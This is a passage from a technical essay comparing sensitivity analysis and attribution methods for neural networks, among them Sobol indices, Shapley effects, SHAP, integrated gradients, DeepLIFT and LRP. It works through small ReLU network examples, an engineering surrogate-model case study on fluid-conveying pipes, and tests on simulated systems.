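At (1, 1), both derivatives are zero and lowering either input alone has no effect, but the total indices of 0.6 show that both inputs matter over the whole range. The mean derivative of 0.5 also showed this, though only the Sobol indices reveal the interaction. The network y = min(x1, 0.5) + min(x2, 0.5) had the same derivative summaries, α-curves and weight-based scores. Its first-order and total indices are equal, at 0.5 for each input, so its inputs don't interact.

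The indices cannot explain the prediction at (1, 1), because they are the same for every prediction the network makes. They are also not enough to identify the kind of interaction. Another network with a single hidden unit, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), has the same variances as the first, because replacing both inputs and the output with one minus their values turns either network into the other.

| | y = min(1, x1 + x2) | y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
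|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each input | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total index of each input | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| y at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| y after lowering x1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, either input alone is enough for the full output, while the second network needs both. The prediction at (1, 1) therefore depends on x1 in the second network but not in the first, yet the two networks have identical Sobol indices.

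The indices also depend on the input distributions. If both inputs of the first network range only from 0 to 0.5, they don't interact and every index is 0.5. If they range from 0.5 to 1, the output is always 1, so there is no variance to divide.

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) point out that an index is a single number, so it does not show whether the output rises steadily with an input, falls, or jumps at a threshold. They recommend also looking at a partial dependence plot, which shows the mean output for each value of one input. With independent inputs, the variance of the plotted curve is the numerator of the first-order index. The curve in step 2 of the calculation above is an example. Because the curve is an average, opposite effects can cancel in it, as they do in the mean derivative.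 Palar and colleagues therefore also plot a separate curve for each case and score the input by the average standard deviation of these curves. For y = x1·x2 with inputs between −1 and 1, the partial dependence plot is flat but the separate curves are not.

### Sobol indices for a pipe

Engineers often train an MLP to imitate a slow simulation and then analyse the MLP. *Vibration Characteristics of Alumina–Steel Axially Functionally Graded Fluid-Conveying Pipes* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a pipe that changes gradually from alumina at one end to steel at the other. The inputs are the fluid's velocity, the pipe's length-to-diameter ratio, and an index k that describes how the material changes along the pipe. The outputs are the first two natural frequencies and the largest deflection. For each output, they trained a separate MLP with hidden layers of 45 and 25 units, using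 270 simulations and keeping 66 for testing. On the test cases, each network explained more than 99% of the variance, and no error exceeded 9%.

They estimated the Sobol indices from 512 base points (N in the procedure above). Their version of the design also puts each column of A into B, so it takes N(2D + 2) runs, or 4,096 for each output. A simulation takes 47 seconds on average, so 4,096 of them would take more than two days, but the MLP takes less than a second for all of them. They also computed SHAP scores for individual predictions and averaged their absolute values.

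| Output | Measure | Velocity | Material index k | Length/diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency | Total Sobol index | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| | Mean absolute SHAP | 5.06 | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| Second frequency | Total Sobol index | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| | Mean absolute SHAP | 2.56 | 6.94 | 3.43 |
| Largest deflection | Total Sobol index | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| | Mean absolute SHAP | 20.70 | 14.66 | 8.27 |

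For the second frequency, the two rankings are exactly opposite. Gao and colleagues attribute this to SHAP averaging absolute contributions while Sobol indices divide the variance. That may be part of the reason, but the methods also used different input distributions. The SHAP scores come from 120 cases from the simulation data, in which five of the eight values of k lie between 0 and 1. The Sobol sample covers 0 to 10, apparently evenly, so only about a tenth of its values are below 1. But k changes the pipe most in that range, because the average share of alumina, 1/(k + 1), falls from 100% to 50% as k goes from 0 to 1, and then to 9% as k goes from 1 to 10. This alone should make k look more important in the SHAP cases. Running both methods on the same inputs would show how much of the disagreement remains.

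A more serious problem is that the simulations never varied velocity and length together. In all 336, either the length was 50 times the diameter or the velocity was 3. Yet the total indices for the first frequency add up to 1.41, and since k hardly matters, almost all of the excess over 1 must come from an interaction between velocity and length, which would account for about 40% of the variance. The interaction may be real, or it may be an artefact of how the network extrapolates. The test cases came from the same two slices as the other simulations, so the network's high accuracy on them is no evidence about the rest of the range, where most of the Sobol sample lies. A hundred new simulations at random points would take about 80 minutes and would show whether the network is accurate there.

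### The cost with many inputs

With 512 base points, the shorter design needs 2,560 runs for three inputs and 4,096 for six. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, it needs 512 × 150,530 runs, or about 77 million. At one millisecond per run, this would take 21 hours, while computing a gradient takes a single backward pass.

An analyst can save many of these runs by screening the inputs first. Scholbeck and colleagues describe this as common practice in sensitivity analysis: a cheap method removes the inputs that clearly don't matter, and the analyst computes Sobol indices only for the rest. Derivatives are suitable for this because they limit how large a total index can be. For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, the limit is

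T_i ≤ (mean squared derivative) / (π²·Var(Y)).

In the small network, the limit is 0.5/(π²/18), or about 0.91, and the true value is 0.6. Because of this limit, an input whose mean squared derivative is close enough to zero must have a small total index, which supports using the RMS derivative to decide which inputs to drop. A large derivative doesn't imply a large total index, as the cube-root example showed.

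Another way is to treat a group of inputs, such as a region of a picture, as a single input. Scholbeck and colleagues note that grouping has been an important topic in sensitivity analysis for decades but became relevant in machine learning only recently.

### Correlated inputs

Everything so far has assumed independent inputs. This is often reasonable for design variables, which an engineer can set freely, but the inputs in most training data are correlated. Tall patients tend to be heavier, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Palar and colleagues' survey lists highly correlated inputs among the engineering conditions that cause problems for explanation methods.

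If the analyst samples dependent inputs independently, she will run the network on cases unlike any in its training data. A medical network will receive patients who are 195 cm tall and weigh 45 kg, and an image classifier will receive coloured noise. Scholbeck and colleagues see some justification for the argument that this is harmless because the outputs are still what the model computes, but they question the value of explaining a model where it does not reflect anything in the world. I think the argument holds for an engineer testing what a network might do with faulty sensor readings, but not for a patient who wants to know why she got her prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing derivatives only where the training data are dense. This is an advantage of derivatives over Sobol indices, because a derivative at an observed case does not require running the network on an unrealistic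 one.

The analyst could instead keep the correlations in the sample. The formulas for S_i and T_i still give numbers, but these are no longer shares of the variance. Take the model y = x1 + x2, where both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The first-order index of each input is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, and the total index is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, and the "total" index is smaller than the first-order one. Both values are correct. Learning x1 removes 90% of the variance because x2 is strongly correlated with it, and once x2 is known, only 10% of the variance is left for x1 to explain. According to *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022), the decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are correlated, and the indices no longer clearly identify where the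 variability comes from.

Statisticians have tried to adapt the decomposition to dependent inputs. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) reports that one well-known version can give an input negative importance, and that it fails when the inputs must add up to a fixed total, as the proportions of cement, sand, gravel and water in concrete do. Another option is to group correlated inputs and compute one index for each group. Iooss and Prieur find this unsatisfactory because the analyst may need a score for each input.

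### Shapley values and Shapley effects

The paper on dependent inputs recommends the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. One has to know what each group of players could earn without the others. The players then join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which her arrival raises the group's earnings. Because this amount depends on who is already there, the Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

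- The shares add up to the whole proceeds.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- A player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- If two games are combined into one, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

The players can be a network's inputs. To explain the rise in the small network's output from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), we define a group's earnings as the output when only the inputs in that group have risen to 1. The first input to rise adds 1, and the second adds 0. Each input rises first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 0.5. These shares are an attribution for one prediction, relative to a baseline of (0, 0).

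Borgonovo and colleagues stress that the same network can have many Shapley values, because the contribution of a group of inputs can be measured in many ways. SHAP measures it by the expected prediction for a single case. Shapley effects are global scores that measure it by the share of the output's variance that the group explains, Var(E[Y | the inputs in the group])/Var(Y). They are never negative and always add up to 1, even if the inputs are correlated. If the inputs are independent, each interaction is divided equally among the inputs involved, and an input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices.

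For a model with two inputs, the Shapley effect of each input is the average of its first-order and total indices. In the small network this is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. In the correlated sum it is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which is sensible because the two inputs have equal variance and enter the model in the same way. But min(x1, 0.5) + min(x2, 0.5) also has Shapley effects of 0.5, although its inputs neither interact nor correlate. An analyst who reports only Shapley effects therefore loses the information about interactions that Sobol indices provide.

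A worse problem for explaining a network is that Shapley effects can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose that y = x1, and that x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. If x2 is added first, it explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, and if it is added second, it explains nothing more. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 0.32, even though changing x2 can never change the output. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) considers this behaviour undesirable. It is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because groups get credit for providing information about the output, and x2 provides some. The result may be what a regulator wants to know if x2 is a protected characteristic and x1 is a proxy for it, but it is wrong as an account of what the network computes.

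Shapley effects are also hard to compute. D inputs form 2^D groups, and for each group the analyst must sample the remaining inputs from their distribution given the values of the group. This keeps the cases realistic but requires knowing how all the inputs depend on one another. Iooss and Prieur describe an algorithm that samples a limited number of orderings of the inputs, which reduces the number of runs but still requires the conditional distributions.

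Borgonovo and colleagues describe a local version of the Shapley effect, which scores each input for a single case. Averaged over all cases, an input's score equals its Shapley effect before division by the variance. For one case, the value of a group of inputs is the squared distance between the overall mean output and the mean output given the group's values. The small network's output at (1, 1) is 1/6 above its mean, so the squared distance is 1/36 and each input gets 1/72. At (0, 0), where the output is 5/6 below its mean, each gets 25/72. These scores help show which cases make an input important. They are less useful for explaining a prediction, because they add up to zero when the output equals its mean, however strongly the inputs affected that output.

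### Interpretation methods as forms of sensitivity analysis

Shapley values are one of several tools that researchers in sensitivity analysis and machine learning developed in parallel. Scholbeck and colleagues use this history to support their broad use of the term "sensitivity analysis". The decomposition behind Sobol indices comes from a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. According to Scholbeck and colleagues, machine-learning researchers later redeveloped its lower-order terms as partial dependence, and many know the full decomposition as "functional ANOVA" but are unaware of its origin. They also find that ablation analysis, which changes the settings of a learning algorithm step by step, is strikingly similar to the older practice of changing one factor at a time.

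In their formal argument, Scholbeck and colleagues treat machine learning as a chain of functions. One function outputs the settings of the learning algorithm, another turns data and settings into a model, and another turns the model into an explanation. Each interpretation method measures how the output of some function in the chain responds to its inputs, so the same method can be applied to different functions. For example, researchers have used partial dependence to study how a prediction depends on the inputs and how a model's error depends on the training settings. Scholbeck and colleagues do not claim that every conceivable interpretation fits this scheme.

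The argument is convincing where the mathematics is the same, as it is for partial dependence and first-order indices. But related methods can still answer different questions, as Shapley effects and total Sobol indices do when they both come from the variance yet disagree about an input that the network ignores. The more useful lesson may be how sensitivity analysts choose an index. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that these analysts formally define what they want to know, such as which inputs matter most or which they can safely fix, and choose an index to match. Machine learning has no agreed definition of an input's true importance, so the method often determines what "important" means. An engineer who wants to know whether she can ignore k when predicting the pipe's second frequency should check the network over the whole range and then look at k's total Sobol index. It is much less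 clear what decision the mean absolute SHAP value should inform.

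## Attribution methods built for neural networks, and the theoretical case against sensitivities

Sobol indices are the same for every prediction, so they cannot be used to identify which of a patient's measurements led to her prediction. The gradient is computed for her own case, but it can be zero for an input that greatly raised her prediction. Between 2015 and 2017, deep learning researchers proposed several attribution methods, partly to avoid this problem. The theoretical argument for these methods uses small examples and axioms that the methods' proponents say every attribution should satisfy.

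### The saturation argument

The simplest example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It is a network with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the whole rise from 0 to 1 must be due to x, because nothing else changed. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input.

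Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the same argument with two inputs, using the small network y = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1). Lowering either input alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so this example also counts against changing one input at a time. The first example does not, because lowering its single input x from 2 to 0 changes the output by the full amount.

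Sundararajan and colleagues turn the argument into an axiom they call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero score. The name is confusing because the derivative, which most people call the sensitivity, fails the axiom. In the small network, take (0, 0.5) as the baseline and (1, 0.5) as the input. The output rises from 0.5 to 1 and only x1 has changed, but the derivative with respect to x1 is zero at the input.

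This axiom is weak because it applies only when a single feature differs. Replacing one input at a time with its baseline value always satisfies it, but still gives both inputs a score of 0 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Completeness is stronger because it requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Here that difference is 1, so at least one score must be nonzero.

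Their other main axiom is implementation invariance, which requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores. Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues think the scores should not depend on this difference. The gradient satisfies the axiom because it depends only on the function.

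Sundararajan, Taly and Yan chose axioms over experiments because they could not think of a test that would distinguish a bad attribution from a bad network or an artefact of the test. For example, one test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the prediction falls. But the prediction may fall only because the training data contained no pictures damaged in this way.

### Integrated gradients

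Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt, with t from 0 to 1

In the small network, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the calculation is short:

1. The points on the line are (t, t).
2. The hidden unit is on while 2t is below 1, so both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half.
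3. Each derivative averages 0.5 and each input has changed by 1, so each score is 0.5.

The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Completeness always holds because the small changes along a path add up to the total change.

For a large network, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, and they advise checking the sum. If we take 20 steps in the small network and use the gradient at the end of each, the gradient is 1 at only nine of the 20 points (the tenth falls on the kink, where we count the gradient as 0). Each score is then 0.45, and their sum of 0.9 is too low, so we need more steps. With 100 steps, each score is 0.49. The number of steps does not depend on the number of inputs, so even 300 backward passes for a photograph are far fewer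 than the 150,529 runs needed to change one pixel value at a time.

Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness and implementation invariance. For example, if x1 rises to 1 before x2 starts to rise, x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths can also achieve this. The Shapley value does so by averaging over one path for each order in which the inputs can change.

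In the small network at (1, 1), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input 0.5. They disagree about min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x1 the whole increase of 1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output would have stayed at 0 if either input had stayed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

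### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each unit's value changes. It then applies the chain rule as for a gradient, but replaces each slope φ′(z_j) by the ratio of the two changes, Δh_j/Δz_j. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

score of input i = Δx_i · [v_1·(Δh_1/Δz_1)·w_1i + … + v_m·(Δh_m/Δz_m)·w_mi].

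In the small network, the values are:

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Hidden unit h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, so each input scores 1·(−1)·0.5·(−1) = 0.5. Completeness holds here as well, under the name "summation-to-delta".

DeepLIFT also avoids a second fault of the gradient, which is that it can jump when the input changes only slightly. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the gradient times the input are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient times the input is 10.1. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives 0.1.

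DeepLIFT takes one backward pass, where integrated gradients take many. Ancona and colleagues describe it as an approximation to integrated gradients that replaces the slope of each unit by an average. The price is implementation invariance, because an average of products is generally not the product of the averages. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always have the same output:

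f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) both networks output 1, and with baseline (0, 0) integrated gradients give attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. A patient should not get a different explanation just because the trained network subtracts the 1 in a different layer. An engineer studying how a network is built might accept the difference, since the two networks do compute the result differently.

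The formula above uses what Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule. Like integrated gradients, it gives the whole of min(x1, x2) to the smaller input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. Take min(x1, x2) as the network x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), again at (1, 3):

1. The sum inside the ReLU gets +1 from x1 and −3 from x2.
2. The +1 raises the hidden unit by 1 if it comes first, and by 0 if the −3 is already there. The average is 0.5.
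3. The −3 changes the unit by 0 if it comes first, and by −1 if it comes second. The average is −0.5.
4. The output subtracts the hidden unit, so x1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 also scores 0.5.

These are the Shapley values. In larger networks the rule only approximates them, because it averages over two orders at each unit rather than over all orders of the inputs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

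Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than these two methods and needs no explicit baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back through the network, keeping the total the same in every layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, write the basic rule as

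R_i = Σ_j R_j · a_i·w_ji / (b_j + Σ_k a_k·w_jk),

where a_i is the value of unit i, and R_j is the relevance of unit j in the next layer. Because the bias b_j is in the denominator, it takes a share of the relevance too.

At (0.3, 0.3) in the small network, the rule works well. The output of 0.6 is the sum of 1 from the bias and −0.4 from the hidden unit, so the hidden unit's relevance is −0.4. The hidden unit's sum is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each input contributed −0.3, or −3/4 of that sum, so it gets −3/4 of the hidden unit's relevance, which is 0.3. Together the two inputs get 0.6, the whole output, and the shares of the two biases cancel.

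At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off. The output consists of 1 from the bias and 0 from the hidden unit, so the bias takes all the relevance. The hidden unit has nothing to pass on, and both inputs get 0. (Leaving the bias out of the denominator, as in the simplest formula in Bach and colleagues' paper, would make the hidden unit's share 0/0.)

LRP fails here for the same reason as the gradient. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the basic rule equals the gradient times the input, apart from a small term that prevents division by zero. This conflicts with Sundararajan and colleagues, who say that LRP satisfies the sensitivity axiom because it uses a baseline, but breaks implementation invariance. LRP does break implementation invariance if the denominator omits the bias, since it then gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f and 2 and −1 for g. If the denominator includes the bias, LRP gives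 3 and −1 for both, so it passes that test and fails on sensitivity instead.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LRP as DeepLIFT with the baseline value of every unit fixed at zero, which explains the result. The hidden unit is 1 at (0, 0) and falls to 0 at (1, 1), and this fall raises the output. With a baseline of zero, the unit's value at (1, 1) equals its baseline, so LRP treats the unit as unchanged.

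LRP has many other rules, and few specialists now use the basic one throughout a network. Anders and colleagues say that it produces poor explanations because the gradients of deep networks are noisy, and that choosing a different rule for each type of layer has become best practice. The "alpha-beta" rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and −β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. Like the basic rule, it gives nothing to a unit whose value is zero, so it does not help at (1, 1). The "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally, gives 0.5 and 0.5, but it would give the same scores even if the weight of x2 were zero.

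### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, applies the Shapley value to one prediction. For a case x, a group S of inputs is worth the expected prediction given their values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The empty group is worth the mean prediction, and the group of all M inputs is worth the prediction itself. The score of input i is the average amount that it adds:

φ_i = Σ_S |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

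where the sum covers all groups S that do not include i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the mean prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every group of other inputs. The proof assumes that each group's value is already defined, so it does not settle whether to compute that value with a conditional expectation, a single baseline or something else. These choices can give very different scores.

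With independent uniform inputs, the small network has a mean output of 5/6. If either input is 1, the output is 1. At (1, 1), whichever input comes first therefore adds 1/6 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 1/12. With the single baseline (0, 0), each scores 0.5.

If the inputs are correlated, SHAP scores based on the conditional expectation can be nonzero for an input that the network does not use, as Shapley effects can. In the earlier example, y = x1 and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. If both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the SHAP scores at (1, 1) are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. This breaks another axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which says that an input must score zero if the function does not depend on it.

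In practice, most analysts have to approximate the conditional expectations. One approximation treats the inputs as independent and fills in the missing ones from the data. Another fills them in with their means, which is exact only if the model is linear. In the small network, the output at the input means, (0.5, 0.5), is already 1, so the second approximation gives each input an attribution of 0 instead of 1/12.

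Kernel SHAP, a model-agnostic form of SHAP, runs the model with various groups of inputs present and the rest filled in, then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the scores. Very small and very large groups get the most weight. With six inputs, a group of one or five has a weight of 1/6, and a group of three has a weight of 1/36. Deep SHAP is made for neural networks. It computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them using DeepLIFT's chain rule.

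### The baseline repairs the fault

All these methods can now be set side by side for the small network at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0):

| Method | Needs the weights | Compares with the output at (0, 0) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Lowering one input at a time to 0 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Basic LRP | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
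| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Access to the layers makes no difference here. LRP uses every weight and gives the wrong total, while Shapley values need only the network's outputs, which are 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The methods that succeed account for the network's behaviour when both inputs are at the baseline. Lowering one input at a time uses baseline values but never sets both inputs to the baseline together.

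For large networks, however, access to the weights saves a lot of time. Computing exact Shapley values for a photograph is infeasible, while DeepLIFT takes one forward pass on the baseline, one on the photograph and one backward pass.

The saturation argument is therefore a good argument against explaining a prediction by the gradient at one point, or by changing one input at a time from that point. It does not count against sensitivity analysis in the statisticians' sense, since the mean derivatives and the total Sobol indices both show that the inputs matter. We get the Shapley scores by changing the inputs one at a time and together, as a sensitivity analyst might, and then dividing the interaction equally. Here the whole change is interaction, so each input gets half.

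It is unclear how often saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did no better than the gradient times the input on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon in such data.

### Different baselines give different scores

The agreement between the successful methods depends on the baseline. For the same prediction at (1, 1), other baselines give these scores for x1 and x2:

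| Baseline | Rise in output | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the baseline is the average input, every method assigns zero to both inputs, the same result that the gradient was criticised for. The zeros are correct for that baseline, since the output did not change. But an analyst who chose the average because it seemed neutral could conclude that neither input matters.

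Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's prediction is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. However, a pixel's score includes its difference from the baseline as a factor, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. If a network recognises penguins by their black backs, the heat map cannot show it. With a white baseline, the back can have a nonzero score, but every white pixel of the belly scores zero.

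For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues use the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, or average the scores over many shuffled versions of the sequence. Engineering variables often have no neutral value; a beam, for example, cannot have a depth of zero. An engineer could use the current design as the baseline, or the minimum that the building code allows, but the scores would mean different things. Shrikumar and colleagues sensibly suggest that analysts ask what they want to measure differences against. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

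### Scores can add up and still be wrong

Completeness fixes the total, not how to divide it. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear model, for which one can divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The total is correct, but every score then has the same sign as the output, even for inputs that lowered it. Take y = x1 − x2 at (3, 1), where the output is 2 and the baseline is (0, 0):

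| Way of dividing the output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient × input | 3 | −1 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 |

All four rows add up to 2, but only the first gives the actual effect of each input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recommends α = 2 and β = 1 partly because they produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which is not evidence that the scores are correct.

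Even well-founded scores leave out how the inputs work together. Three networks from the earlier comparisons have an output of 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values give each input 0.5 in all of them:

| Network | Score of each input | y after lowering x1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| min(x1, 0.5) + min(x2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

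The scores do not show whether one input alone would be enough, which is probably the first thing someone relying on the prediction would want to know. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

No method that gives each input a single score can solve this. In the first network, lowering x1 or x2 alone leaves the output unchanged, but lowering both reduces it by 1. The two scores would each have to be 0 and yet add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues call the general requirement Sensitivity-n, which says that the scores of any n inputs should add up to the change in output from removing them. They prove that none of the methods they studied, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, meets it for every n unless the network behaves linearly.

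Completeness can also make strong evidence look weak. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x1 + x2, so it is 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0) and cannot exceed 1. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, x1 scores 0.5. If both are 100, the same rise is split equally between them, so x1 scores only 0.25 although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore advise explaining the sum before the sigmoid instead of the final probability. x1 then scores 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

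A score can also describe the network's function correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. This can happen when the network uses one input (a "suppressor variable") only to cancel noise in another.

### When zero is the right answer

Suppose the small network's output is a patient's predicted risk, and her inputs are (1, 1). The attributions assign half of the rise from the baseline to each factor. She would be wrong to infer from this that reducing x1 alone will lower the predicted risk, because even reducing it to 0 changes nothing. The zero gradient correctly indicates that a small change will not help. It would mislead her only if she took it to mean that no change would help, since lowering both factors far enough does.

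Attributions are more useful than sensitivities for finding out what a network relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. They then examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom and bond information, so the network could not tell those atoms apart. In another network, which classified questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. A developer would want to correct both faults, and would not need to know what a small change to the input would do.

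## Tests on simulated systems, including the work of Bai and others

The networks in the examples so far were small enough to check by hand. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large trained network, so researchers also test measures on simulated systems, where they know how the data arose. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a formula and a distribution for the inputs, often including an input that has no effect.
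2. Generate cases from the formula and add some noise.
3. Train a network on the cases.
4. Score the inputs and compare the scores with each input's importance in the formula.

Pizarroso and colleagues trained an MLP on Y = X1² − 0.5·X2, and the network's derivatives came close to those of the formula. Tests like this take little effort and can be repeated many times, but their results depend on what the researcher counts as the right answer.

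### Choosing the right answer

A formula does not determine which of its inputs matters most. For Y = X1² − 0.5·X2, with independent, normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and variance 1 and no noise, four reasonable definitions of importance give:

| Definition of importance | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Y | 0 | −0.33 |
| Mean derivative | 0 | −0.5 |
| RMS derivative | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sobol index | 0.89 | 0.11 |

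X1 accounts for 89% of the variance in Y but has no correlation with it, because Y rises equally whether X1 moves up or down from zero. The mean derivative would pass and the Sobol index would fail a test that uses correlation as the ground truth, and the results would be reversed if the test used the share of variance instead.

The network may also not have learned the formula. Suppose that the target is x1, and that x2 has a 0.99 correlation with x1. A network that computes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 will explain 99.5% of the target's variance, but its derivatives are 0.5 and 0.5, while those of the formula are 1 and 0. A measure that gives 0.5 and 0.5 describes the network correctly, but the test would count this as a failure. The problem is smaller when the inputs are independent, because a network that is accurate over their whole range must have learned something close to the formula.

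### Bai's Bayesian networks

Bai, Qiu and Cao (2009), in *Factor Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariable Systems Using Bayesian Neural Networks*, used simulated systems to test the connection-weight method, which scores an input by summing the products of weights along its paths to the output. After describing measures to keep the network model stable, they train two types of Bayesian neural network, one with linear and one with partly linear transfer (activation) functions. They conclude that Bayesian neural networks, together with connection weights, have "distinct advantages" over other network models for evaluating how much each independent variable contributes to a dependent one.

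A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its weights and updates it with the data. The starting distribution usually favours small weights, so the network is less likely to fit noise with large weights that cancel each other. This plausibly makes weight-based scores more stable. But how far the result applies depends more on the transfer function.

If every transfer function is linear, each hidden unit passes on any change in full, so an input's connection-weight score is exactly its slope. A linear regression on the same data would give these slopes directly. If connection weights recover the true coefficients of a simulated linear system, this shows that the training worked, but it does not test the scoring method, which is exact for any linear network, whatever its weights. If the system is nonlinear, a linear network can only learn a linear approximation to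 it. For Y = X1² − 0.5·X2, the best linear approximation gives X1 a coefficient of zero.

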